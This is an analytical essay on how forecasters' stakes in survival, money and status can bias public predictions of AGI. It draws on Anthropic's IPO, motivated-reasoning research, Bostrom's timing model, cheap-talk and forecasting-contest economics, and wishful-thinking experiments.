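# How survival, money and status can bias public forecasts of advanced AI

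## Three motives and the ways they can change a forecast

Forecasts of advanced AI are public claims about when machines will match or surpass people at intellectual work, and about what will happen then. Many of the people who make these forecasts have a personal stake in them. They may run a company that needs investors, hope that AI will cure the disease they expect to die of, or have spent years being known for predicting advanced AI or for dismissing it. Listeners can rarely check a forecast before its date arrives, so they often judge it by who made it.

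Before the AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, for example, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors in a promotional video that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), he meant an age in which humanity solves problems that have eluded it for millennia, and he added that the company had to manage the risks carefully. The forecast has a condition and no date, so it is nearly impossible to score.

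Amodei's stakes are easier to identify. WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held 3.6% to 3.7% of the voting common shares, and that each expected to keep a holding worth more than $17 billion after selling about $250 million of it. His stakes also involve illness and death. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* describes a message from the day of the listing in which Amodei recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and described how AI could speed up medicine. He also pledged to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe, and he would lose standing if he broke that promise.

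None of this shows that Amodei is wrong or insincere. He trained in biophysics before he worked on AI, and someone who already believed that AI would cure diseases would have good reason to start an AI company. His belief may have led to his stake in AI, rather than resulted from it.

### AGI, timelines and stakes

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define it differently, so two people with the same expectations can name years that are far apart. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability in nearly every field. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and a short timeline is a forecast that it will arrive soon. The idea is easy to get wrong, even for people who use it daily. In July 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative,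 gave the interviewer Rob Wiblin a list of 14 mistakes he sees people make about timelines.

A stake is anything the forecaster gains or loses if the forecast is believed or comes true, apart from being accurate. Investors hand over money as soon as they believe a forecast, but someone hoping for a cure for ageing benefits only if the cure arrives. Convincing an audience that it is close does little for the speaker's own health, unless this attracts enough money and staff to speed up the work. Lying therefore makes more sense for someone who wants money or status than for someone who hopes to be cured.

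### Three routes from a stake to a slanted record

Suppose ten people speak at a conference and eight of them say they expect AGI within five years. This could mislead the audience in three ways. In **motivated reasoning**, the eight believe what they say, partly because they want it to be true, so they mislead themselves as well as the audience. In **strategic misstatement**, a speaker privately expects AGI in twenty years but says five because investors are in the room, so only the audience ends up with a false belief. A **selection effect** can mislead the audience even if none of the speakers is biased. People who expected AGI in 2090 may have gone to work on something else, or the organisers may not have thought them worth inviting, so the audience would be wrong to treat the ten as a fair sample.

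Detecting each of these takes different evidence. A gap between the public and private record can reveal strategic misstatement, such as when an email, a bet or a pension plan contradicts a speech. The same search would find nothing on a motivated reasoner, who believes the forecast and would write the same date in a diary and bet on it. The signs of motivated reasoning are a belief that changes with the forecaster's stake when the evidence has not changed, or a habit of checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Selection can be detected only by counting the people who did not speak, for example by polling the whole field and comparing the answers with the panel's.

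### How motivated reasoning works

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they search their memory for supporting facts and rules. This search biases their conclusion because they retrieve only part of what they know. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have retrieved a different part if they had wanted a different answer.

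In one experiment that Kunda ran with two colleagues, participants led to see introversion as desirable recalled more introverted episodes from their own lives than participants led to see extraversion as desirable. In another, participants led to favour introversion were quicker to recall such episodes. In a related study, the same manipulation changed how people rated themselves, but only within limits, as extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than introverts did. Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

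A forecaster can reasonably defend a wide range of AGI timelines. There are no earlier AGIs to average, and the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give test scores, computing costs and earlier failed predictions. Vague terms widen the range further. Kunda cites work by David Dunning and colleagues in which people rated themselves above average mostly on traits open to interpretation, and did so less when the experimenters supplied a specific definition. By analogy, a forecaster who has not settled what would count as AGI will find it easier to arrive at the year they prefer.

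Expertise may not reduce bias much. Kunda describes an experiment in which participants watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid that person more attention and remembered more about them, but they also liked the person better, and the extra attention did not account for the liking. She thinks they wanted to know the truth but also wanted it to be pleasant. The head of an AI laboratory could similarly know more than most critics and still favor the conclusions they want to be true. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people assess risk, said in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can bias slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that researchers have found this at least sometimes among expert scientists.

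In several of the studies Kunda reviewed, participants showed less bias when they knew they would have to justify their views to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. By that standard, a journalist who asks a forecaster to defend a date is usually too late, because the forecaster has already seen the evidence.

Misstatement can also turn into sincere belief. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people who had agreed to describe a dull task as enjoyable later rated it at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, against a baseline of about −0.45. Their ratings moved towards what they had said but stayed well short of it. A spokesman who begins by exaggerating a date might drift towards believing it in the same way, and his private papers from then on would no longer reveal the misstatement.

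It is hard to establish how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. Kunda notes the main objection, which critics pressed in the 1970s, that people may reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed, rather than because they want them to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists telling motivated reasoning from other sources of bias among the field's open questions. Two AI researchers with different starting assumptions can read the same test results and make forecasts that differ by decades without a motive influencing either of them.

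### Who gains from which forecast

Forecasts of AGI usually cover when it will come and whether it will go well, and a forecaster's personal stake can affect either prediction.

| Speaker | Main stake | Forecast that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Person hoping for a cure for ageing | Survival | Soon and good |
| Person afraid of being killed by AI | Survival | Not soon, or not dangerous |
| Laboratory raising capital | Money | Soon |
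| AI safety charity | Money and career | Soon and dangerous |
| Researcher with a rival approach | Career and status | Not soon by current methods |
| Professional sceptic | Money and status | Not soon |
| Speaker whose audience rewards boldness | Status | A near or striking date |
| Speaker whose audience rewards caution | Status | A late date, a wide range or no date |

Survival, money and status can each influence people on both sides of the debate about advanced AI, so it is easy to accuse someone of a motive. If a critic could have explained the opposite forecast just as easily, the explanation is weak evidence of bias. Critics ought to say which way they expect a motive to bias a forecast before seeing the forecast.

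### Survival

Someone who expects AI to cure ageing would like it to arrive soon enough to help them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed that people tend to predict welcome technologies for dates within their own lifetimes, which he called the Maes-Garreau law. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) addresses the separate question of how much a person could gain, and gives numerical estimates. He asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them, but who will die of the disease without it.

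He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is roughly 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises expected years of life whenever

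(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the same reasoning would give a limit of one in three.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. A delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks that risk. The wait that gives the most expected years of life is

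*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Take a risk of 50% today that falls by a tenth every year. The formula gives a wait of a little over nine years. Changing only the death rate before launch shows how far people's interests diverge: for someone with 60 years left the best wait is nearly 13 years, and for someone with ten years left it is about four months.

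Bostrom likewise concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, ill or badly off should want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. More elaborate versions of the model change the waiting times but not this pattern. Risk aversion lengthens the wait, and a better quality of life afterwards shortens it. In many versions the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, because researchers could learn most about safety once they had the actual system to study. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier and simpler analysis, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger ones.

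These calculations concern what people have reason to want. They do not show that such reasons have shortened anyone's timeline, though they suggest that an ageing forecaster who believes in the cure could be very strongly tempted. Bostrom notes that stated preferences may not follow self-interest, since a grandmother, for example, may think first of her grandchildren. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that a full judgement would have to consider other important factors.

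People who think that AI will probably kill them, or who expect little from life extension, have the opposite wish. For them, early AGI is bad news, and it is comforting to believe that AGI is far off or harmless. But some frightened people still make forecasts they dread. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and writes that, at 58, he worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65. We are more likely to hear from people like him, because people whose fear led them to look away are unlikely to publish essays about it.

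### Money and career

An AI laboratory has to raise money years before most of the returns come in. Anthropic's share sale brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reported that investors were worried at the time that spending on AI might be hard to justify. The company had also committed to more than $450 billion of computing costs by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Existing products could pay for some of this, since revenue was already $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but an investor who expected AI to stall would have much less reason to buy shares.

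The prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells shares, makes the link to AGI fairly direct. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reported that Anthropic in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the work the world's knowledge workers did in 2025. That figure matters to an investor only if AI can do a large part of that work, which is close to what AGI means.

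Raising money also gives a company reason to be restrained in its forecasts, because shareholders can sue if it hides risks from them. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the filing has about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that revenue would not keep growing at its recent pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the company had played down the danger. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, even though the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI. If he is right, a laboratory benefits most from telling investors that advanced AI will arrive soon and be manageable. This is some evidence against the popular suspicion that laboratories exaggerate danger to make their products look powerful, although a company can tell different audiences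 different things.

A charity that works on AI safety competes with other causes for donors, and its appeal is strongest if AGI is both near and dangerous. If AGI is distant or safe, the money has better uses elsewhere, at least for now. A researcher who is trying to build AI in some other way stands to lose grants and students if current methods reach AGI first. Professional sceptics make money from books and talks about their doubts. These sums are tiny compared with the value of a founder's shares, but someone whose whole salary depends on one grant may care about it as much as a billionaire cares about another billion.

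Forecasts can also influence which careers people choose. Those who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a laboratory or a safety group, while others tend to stay where they are. A poll of laboratory staff could therefore find short timelines even if nobody there had changed a forecast to suit an employer.

### Status

Different audiences reward different forecasts with status. A near date makes a better headline than a range from 2030 to 2100, and a speaker who gets it right can enjoy the reputation for years. In a university department where people remember earlier disappointments in AI, predicting an advance that doesn't happen may hurt a researcher's reputation more than failing to predict one that does, so it is safer to give a late date or none at all. Amodei's "if we do this right" offers similar protection, because if the advances he describes don't appear, he can say that it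 wasn't done right. Forecasters can also look obtuse to their colleagues if their timelines are much longer than the group's, or gullible if they are much shorter.

Status may also matter more than its cash value suggests. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a proposal that money and comfort cause motivated reasoning only to the extent that they affect a person's sense of identity. They find it plausible that identity is the key variable, but want more research because similar biases appear in simple learning tasks that barely involve identity. If the proposal is right, owning shares influences forecasts less than it seems to, because an owner can sell them. Someone who has been known for ten years for predicting or debunking AGI can't give up that identity in the same way.

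## Theories of forecasters who want more than accuracy

Economists have built separate models of forecasters motivated by hope, money or status. The models are simplified, but each gives a reason for the bias and so predicts when it should grow, shrink or disappear. Those predictions make the models easier to test than a general suspicion about someone's motives.

### Hope and fear

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model wishful thinking, which is motivated reasoning that makes a desired outcome seem more likely. Their model starts from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier today, even if the money never comes. But they also act on that belief, so they save too little. They can't enjoy the hope and also plan their finances around a more sober estimate. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people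 end up with the beliefs that make them happiest on average over their lives, counting both the pleasure of hoping and the results of their decisions.

A forecaster who weighs the pleasure of hope against the losses from error usually ends up with some bias. Suppose a man of 60 is deciding how much to save for old age, and the right amount depends on how likely AI is to cure ageing in his lifetime. If he overrates that chance by one percentage point, he still saves nearly the right amount and loses almost nothing. His losses grow roughly with the square of the error, so overrating it by ten points loses him about a hundred times as much. The pleasure he gets from hope grows in proportion to the error, so ten points of extra hope feel about ten times as good as one.

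To put made-up numbers on this, let each extra point of hope be worth 10 units of happiness, and let an error of *d* points cost *d*²/2 units. His net gain is

10*d* − *d*²/2

which is largest when *d* is 10. If mistakes were ten times as costly, he would do best to overrate the chance by only one point. If he had no decision to make, hope would cost him nothing and could grow until he felt certain, although people in the model can't believe in something that is actually impossible.

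Someone who writes online that AGI will arrive by 2030, and changes nothing else in their life, makes almost no decisions based on that forecast. The head of a laboratory who has to decide how many data centres to build would lose far more from the same mistake. On this theory, hope should distort the laboratory head's forecast less, unless they also get more pleasure from hoping.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people can be drawn to gambles that resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a very large gain, even when the gamble loses money on average. A cure for ageing looks like such a gamble to anyone who thinks it unlikely, particularly if they accept Bostrom's figure of a 1,400-year life expectancy. It should therefore be unusually tempting to overestimate the chance of a cure.

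The same motive can also lead people to opposite beliefs. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, everyone is identical and has the same facts about a risky asset, which has a 75% chance of paying 1.20 and otherwise pays 0.40. People with accurate beliefs would not trade it. But 78% of them come to believe the chance of the good result is 82%, and they buy. The other 22% put the chance at 38% and bet against the asset. Both groups enjoy looking forward to a win. By analogy, an AI enthusiast and an AI sceptic could both be wishful thinkers if each has something to gain from being right.

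People in Brunnermeier and Parker's model don't know that they are biased, so they will bet money on their beliefs, but large sums make them more careful. In one example, someone with an uncertain income can buy insurance at a fair price. The person stays optimistic and turns it down if the risk is small, but may take a more realistic view and buy it if the risk is large. A wishful forecaster should therefore accept a small bet on an early date for AGI, while the prospect of betting half their savings should bring their estimate closer to the evidence. Brunnermeier and Parker also conjecture that people judge probabilities better when they face the same problem repeatedly, which nobody can do with the arrival of AGI.

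Fear works in a similar way, but the pleasant belief is that nothing bad will happen. Brunnermeier and Parker describe an earlier model by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which people take jobs in a dangerous industry, convince themselves that the work is safe, and may then fail to buy safety equipment. An AI researcher who worried about the technology could play down the danger for the same reason. But this theory can't easily explain people such as Häggström, whose fear should have made advanced AI seem further away or less dangerous. The evidence may have convinced them, or they may have another motive, such as wanting to alarm the public into acting.

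It is unclear how the mind could strike such a balance, because some part of it would have to keep track of the true probability to find the most enjoyable mistake. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people start out optimistic and think harder when more is at stake, but they admit that this account of the brain is speculative. In their basic model, beliefs can also drift as far from the evidence as the consequences allow, whereas Kunda found that people need at least a plausible case for what they want to believe. Nobody has measured how much pleasure people get from expecting AGI, so the model can help predict the direction of a bias but not how many years it adds to or removes from a forecast.

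### Money

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it commits them to nothing and no one can check it. A date for AGI given in an interview comes close. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more but wants something slightly different. Its main theorem still holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof in a *Corrigendum*.

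Suppose the head of an AI laboratory knows how close AGI is, on a scale *t* from 0 (very distant) to 1 (imminent). An investor knows only that every value is equally likely. The investor chooses an amount to invest, *a*, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to match *t*. The laboratory head wants a little more than that, *t* + *b*, where *b* measures the conflict between them. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual investment and the one they wanted:

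Investor's loss = (*a* − *t*)²

Laboratory head's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

Suppose a laboratory head wants an investor's estimate to be 0.1 above the true value *t*, so *b* is 0.1. If the investor believed every exact claim, a laboratory head who knew that *t* was 0.3 would claim 0.4. An investor who noticed would subtract 0.1 from every claim, so the laboratory head would claim 0.5. Claims would keep rising until they bunched at the top of the scale, where the investor could learn very little from them.

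A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose the laboratory head says only whether *t* is below or above some cut-off *c*. The investor will then invest the midpoint of the range, which is *c*/2 after hearing "below" and (1 + *c*)/2 after hearing "above". For neither side to want to change its behaviour, a laboratory head who knows that *t* is exactly *c* must find the two amounts equally good. This means that the amount they want, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

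*c* + *b* = ½ [ *c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2 ]

*c* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the investor puts in either 0.15 or 0.65. A laboratory head who knows that *t* is 0.2 would like an investment of 0.3. They tell the truth and get 0.15, because the only exaggeration available would get them 0.65, which is further from 0.3.

The speaker can make more detailed statements only if the conflict is smaller. In this version of the model, the speaker can use *N* messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. At *b* = 0.05, the speaker can use up to three messages, with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. At *b* = 0.1, the maximum is two. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the cut-off between the two messages falls to zero, and the speaker can convey nothing.

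The investor in this model loses detail but isn't misled. After hearing "above 0.3", they invest 0.65, which is right on average. Their average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if they heard nothing and zero if they heard the exact truth. The laboratory head doesn't gain either, since the average investment is the same as under full honesty. Both would be better off if the laboratory head could promise to be exact and be believed.

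A forecast misleads people only if they take it too literally or misjudge what the speaker wants. In the model, this can't happen because the listener knows exactly how large *b* is. A professional investor might have a fair idea of its size, but someone who reads a chief executive's prediction in a newspaper probably doesn't.

The model also depends on the speaker not wanting too much. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that cheap talk conveys nothing if the speaker prefers a higher response whatever the truth is. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a firm asks job applicants how good they are, and every applicant says they are good. A founder who always wants more money, however distant AGI is, is like those applicants. A founder who feared being left with debts and empty data centres would want only somewhat more money than the facts justified, so their forecasts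 could be partly informative.

Communication can fail even when the speaker and listener want the same thing. Sobel shows that every cheap-talk model also has a stable outcome in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them. Economists have proposed ways of choosing among the possible outcomes, but the basic model doesn't determine which one a real speaker and audience will reach.

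Sobel describes work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh showing that a speaker whose absolute claims are uninformative may still be believable about a ranking. A founder who would exaggerate progress in every field could credibly say that AI will master programming before plumbing, as long as they gain equally from enthusiasm about either. Proof does more than rankings to make claims credible. If laboratories can show what their systems do but can't fake it, the one with the best system will show it. The next best will then do the same, because silence would make its system look worse than it is, and so on down the line. This assumes that every laboratory wants to look as advanced as possible, so it fails if one keeps a system secret for security reasons.

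Real forecasters also face consequences for lying, for example when shareholders sue or journalists find a contradictory email. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying to the model. Speakers then tend to exaggerate by a limited amount, and listeners who understand this will correct for it. Limited exaggeration seems closer to how technology companies talk than a choice between "below 0.3" and "above 0.3".

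### Status

A forecaster who wants attention has to be right when few others are. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose pay depends partly on the publicity they bring their employers. In the model, all the forecasters have the same information, agree on the probabilities and know what the others are predicting. Those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally. If an outcome has probability *f* and *n* forecasters have predicted it, each of them can expect *f*/*n* of the publicity.

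Suppose ten forecasters compete for a prize that is split equally among those who correctly predict whether AGI will arrive by a certain date, and all of them think there is a 40% chance that it will. If nine have predicted that it won't, the tenth can expect 0.60/10, or 0.06 of the prize, by joining them, and 0.40/1, or 0.40, by predicting that it will. Others have the same reason to switch until six predict that it won't arrive and four predict that it will. Everyone then expects 0.10 of the prize. Any further switch would lower a forecaster's expected share, to 0.08 for someone moving from the six to the four and to about 0.086 for someone moving the other way.

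The four forecasters have no doubts about the probabilities. They publicly predict something they think will probably not happen, which is sensible given what they want. When there are more than two outcomes, the share of forecasters predicting each one matches its probability. People who agree completely can therefore appear to disagree, and a newspaper would be wrong to report the split as a dispute among experts.

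Most forecasters also want to be roughly right, so in Laster and colleagues' model, forecasters earn less the further their forecasts are from the average expected outcome. Suppose 20 forecasters agree that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in 2030, a 50% chance in 2040 and a 25% chance in 2050. If only publicity counts, five name 2030, ten name 2040 and five name 2050. If naming 2030 or 2050, each a decade from the average, also costs 5% of the prize, about 14 name 2040 and three name each of the other years.

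Employers differ in how much they care about accuracy. Frequent users of forecasts keep track of how well each forecaster does, while occasional users are drawn to whoever did best last time. In the model, forecasters who sell to occasional users make the highest and lowest predictions, while those who work for frequent users stay near the middle.

Laster and colleagues also show that the average forecast can remain accurate even when many individual forecasts are biased. They prove this for outcomes spread evenly on either side of the average. Possible dates for AGI probably aren't spread evenly, since AGI could be centuries away but can't arrive in the past. The average forecast date could therefore be somewhat off if forecasters care about both accuracy and publicity.

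The model's forecasters all have the same information, which is implausible for AI researchers. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen instead gave each forecaster some private information in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). They found that when only the most accurate forecaster wins, forecasters exaggerate how much their information differs from the common view. The result changes when forecasters want to convince an audience that they are well informed.

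For example, suppose the common view is that advanced AI will arrive in 2050, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and both deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 2040. An audience that expected honesty would work backwards from 2040 and conclude that the evidence had pointed to 2030. But the forecaster thinks 2040 is the most likely date, so they would look more talented if their evidence appeared to have pointed there. They therefore say 2045, halfway between 2050 and 2040. Once audiences learn to expect this, the slant disappears but forecasts become vaguer, much as in the model of cheap talk.

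David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) gives a different reason for staying close to the crowd. They studied managers who make investments one after another and want to look capable. Good managers tend to notice the same things and so make the same mistakes, while poor managers make different mistakes from one another. A manager who fails alone therefore seems incompetent, when the same failure shared with others could have seemed like bad luck.

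The effect can be strong. Imagine that half of all forecasters are good and the rest are guessing, and nobody knows who is who. The good ones all see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. The guessers are right half the time. Anna makes a yes-or-no forecast, and then Ben makes one. If the audience assumes that both of them are reporting their own evidence, it will later put these probabilities on Ben being good:

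| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Anna | 65% | 46% |
| Ben disagreed with Anna | 53% | 13% |

Suppose Ben's evidence contradicts Anna's forecast. He has no reason to think he is more likely to be right than she is, so he can expect a rating of about 56% if he agrees with her and 33% if he doesn't. He therefore agrees with her. If the audience realises he would have copied her whatever his evidence showed, it learns nothing about him and his rating stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. A third forecaster might then count two people on Anna's side, although only her evidence supports her forecast.

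Ben gains by copying Anna only if good forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If they made mistakes independently, his rating would depend only on whether he was right. AI researchers rely on many of the same test results and trends in computing power, so shared mistakes are plausible. Their forecasts could then look like a consensus of many people when most of them have added little evidence of their own.

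Status can therefore push forecasts apart or together, depending on what the audience rewards. But the contest and herding models both assume that the audience finds out who was right. An economist learns within about a year whether a growth forecast was accurate, but someone who predicts AGI for 2045 can get attention for two decades before anyone can check. Until then, the forecaster's status depends on how the prediction sounds, which these models don't cover.

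### Where the predictions differ

The models disagree about what should happen to a forecast when the speaker's circumstances change but the evidence doesn't.

| Situation | Wishful thinking | Strategic misstatement for money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private or anonymous forecast | Stays the same | Moves towards the speaker's real belief | Moves towards the speaker's real belief |
| Bet | Persists, but shrinks if the bet is large and expected | Shrinks | Shrinks if the bet is secret; a public bet can win attention |
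| New audience | Stays the same | Changes if the listeners have different money or power to give | Changes if the listeners admire different forecasts |
| Pattern across forecasters | Leans towards what each person wants | Leans towards the decision that pays each speaker | Spreads out in a contest and bunches together in a herd |

Private forecasts separate wishful thinking from the money and status motives, but they don't separate those two from each other. Comparing audiences helps with that. If a founder gives investors an early date and academic colleagues a late one, either motive could explain the difference. If the founder also gives the early date to admirers who have no money to invest, status becomes the better explanation. None of these comparisons works well once a speaker believes their own exaggeration.

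Bets are also weaker evidence of what forecasters believe than they seem. A founder who hopes to raise a billion dollars can afford to lose $10,000 on a public bet, and may regard the loss as advertising. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to bet on it because they could never collect, and someone who expects AI to make everyone rich may not care much about winning. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is insincere, unless the terms address these problems, for instance by paying upfront the person who expects a catastrophe.

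Even a clear bias in a long series of forecasts can have several causes. Laster and colleagues mention Takatoshi Ito's finding that currency forecasters lean towards outcomes that would help their employers. Ito could not tell whether this came from unconscious wishes or deliberate slanting. Laster and colleagues also discuss a rival to their own theory, proposed by Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann, in which overconfident forecasters stray from the consensus because they give it too little weight. Unlike a forecaster seeking publicity, an overconfident one would make the same prediction in private.

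Forecasts can be biased without self-deception, dishonesty or vanity if the forecaster considers some errors worse than others. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that the standard statistical tests can hardly distinguish this kind of rational forecaster from an irrational one. Consider an official who is preparing a country for AGI and thinks that each year of being caught unprepared would do three times as much harm as each year of preparing too early. The official should plan around the date with a 25% chance of AGI arriving before it. If the official announces that date as a forecast, AGI will probably arrive later, and the official will seem biased towards short timelines. Elliott and colleagues propose tests that estimate how much worse a forecaster considers some errors than others while checking for irrationality. These tests need a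 long run of forecasts and outcomes, which nobody can collect for AGI. Asking the official for the probability of AGI by several dates would avoid much of the confusion, because those probabilities don't depend on how harmful it would be to be unprepared.

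## Experiments on hope, fear, money and the wish to persuade

People who hope for AGI may have gone into AI because they already expected it, so comparing them with sceptics can't show that hope shortened their timelines. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning what participants stand to gain. If two groups see the same evidence and differ only in their stakes, a gap between their average beliefs must come from the stakes or from chance. Most of these experiments are about wheat prices, lawsuits or striped patterns, and most take about an hour or less.

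### Money

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, asked 145 Oxford students to predict the price of wheat. He told about half that they were farmers, who would sell wheat at the price on day 100, and the rest that they were bakers, who would have to buy it at that price. All the students saw the same 12 charts, adapted from real share prices, and the price they had to predict could be anywhere between £4,000 and £16,000. In the standard sessions, students received £1 in real money for every £1,000 of profit on the wheat, and up to £1 more for an accurate prediction.

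On average, the farmers' predictions were £452 higher than the bakers', with a standard error of £123, a difference of a little under 4% of the price range. After allowing for differences between the charts, a student's role explained less than 2% of the variation in predictions. Mayraz had no neutral group, so he couldn't tell whether the farmers, the bakers or both were too optimistic.

The true gap may be larger, because cautious students might have used the accuracy bonus to offset a bad wheat price. Farmers would then deliberately guess low, and bakers high. Thirteen students admitted they hadn't always reported their best guess. Mayraz left them out of the main result, and including them reduces the gap to £390.

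He also tested Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people balance the pleasure of hope against the harm from mistakes. On his reading of the model, doubling the reward for accuracy should halve the bias. The gap was £298 when the bonus was at most £1, so it should have been about £149 with a £2 bonus and £60 with a £5 bonus. Instead, it was £569 and £645. Chance could explain the increase, but the results were hard to reconcile with a fall of the predicted size (*p* = 0.014). The test was limited because even a £5 bonus was less than half of the £12 that a student could make on the wheat.

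The gap varied more with the chart. It was £635 on the six charts that left students least confident and £269 on the other six. Halving the money that depended on the wheat price roughly halved the gap, from £495 to £260, but too few students took part in the low-stakes sessions to rule out chance.

The gap was £628 among the more confident students and £276 among those with little confidence in their predictions, although the evidence for this difference was fairly weak. If the gap arose because some students thought the price was impossible to predict and typed in whatever number they liked, it should have been largest among those with little confidence.

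A later attempt to repeat the experiment found the opposite. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, recruited 181 people online and asked them to make 20 price predictions on a scale from $500 to $16,000. On average, the bakers predicted prices $427 higher than the farmers did. Compared with a neutral group, the bakers guessed $189 more and the farmers $238 less, so both leaned towards the outcome that would hurt them. Only farmers who were comfortable with risk leaned towards high prices.

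The setup differed in ways that could matter. Huseynov and colleagues paid $8 for taking part and $10 for a prediction within $50 of the right answer, but they mention no payment that depended on the wheat price. If the farmers gained no money from high prices, they had little reason to wish for them. The regression table also gives standard errors of zero for the main comparison, which can't be right, so the precision of the result is hard to judge.

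Huseynov and colleagues ran another experiment with cattle producers, who watched videos of 18 bulls and predicted their market prices as either buyers or sellers. They report that the producers were biased towards optimism, but that the bias disappeared when they also saw measures of each bull's breeding value. Mayraz likewise found that people are less biased when the evidence leaves them less uncertain.

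### Arguing a side

Mayraz describes earlier experiments by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Before the two sides negotiated, each person predicted how much the judge would award, and earned more for an accurate prediction. The plaintiffs predicted significantly larger awards than the defendants did. This disagreement led some pairs to miss a settlement that would have left both better off.

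Mayraz points out another possible explanation besides wishful thinking. People who were preparing to negotiate may have concentrated on arguments for their own side, then based their predictions on what they remembered best. Babcock and colleagues studied this by varying when people learned their role. Those who read the case before learning their role disagreed much less, which suggests that much of the bias arose during reading. AI forecasters are rarely in that position, since a laboratory founder or a professional sceptic has usually spent years reading about AI with a side already chosen.

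Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied people who wanted to persuade others but had no financial stake in the facts. They were experienced debaters at international competitions, randomly assigned to argue for or against a topical motion. The debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in its position. An earlier version, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), reports that they were also more willing to donate to causes that matched their side. The researchers paid for truthful answers, which gave the debaters a reason to report what they actually believed.

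The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies of self-persuasion, but they remained after an hour of argument with the other side, and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy didn't remove them. People who argue about AGI in public may therefore convince themselves of the position they defend, even if they regularly debate well-informed opponents.

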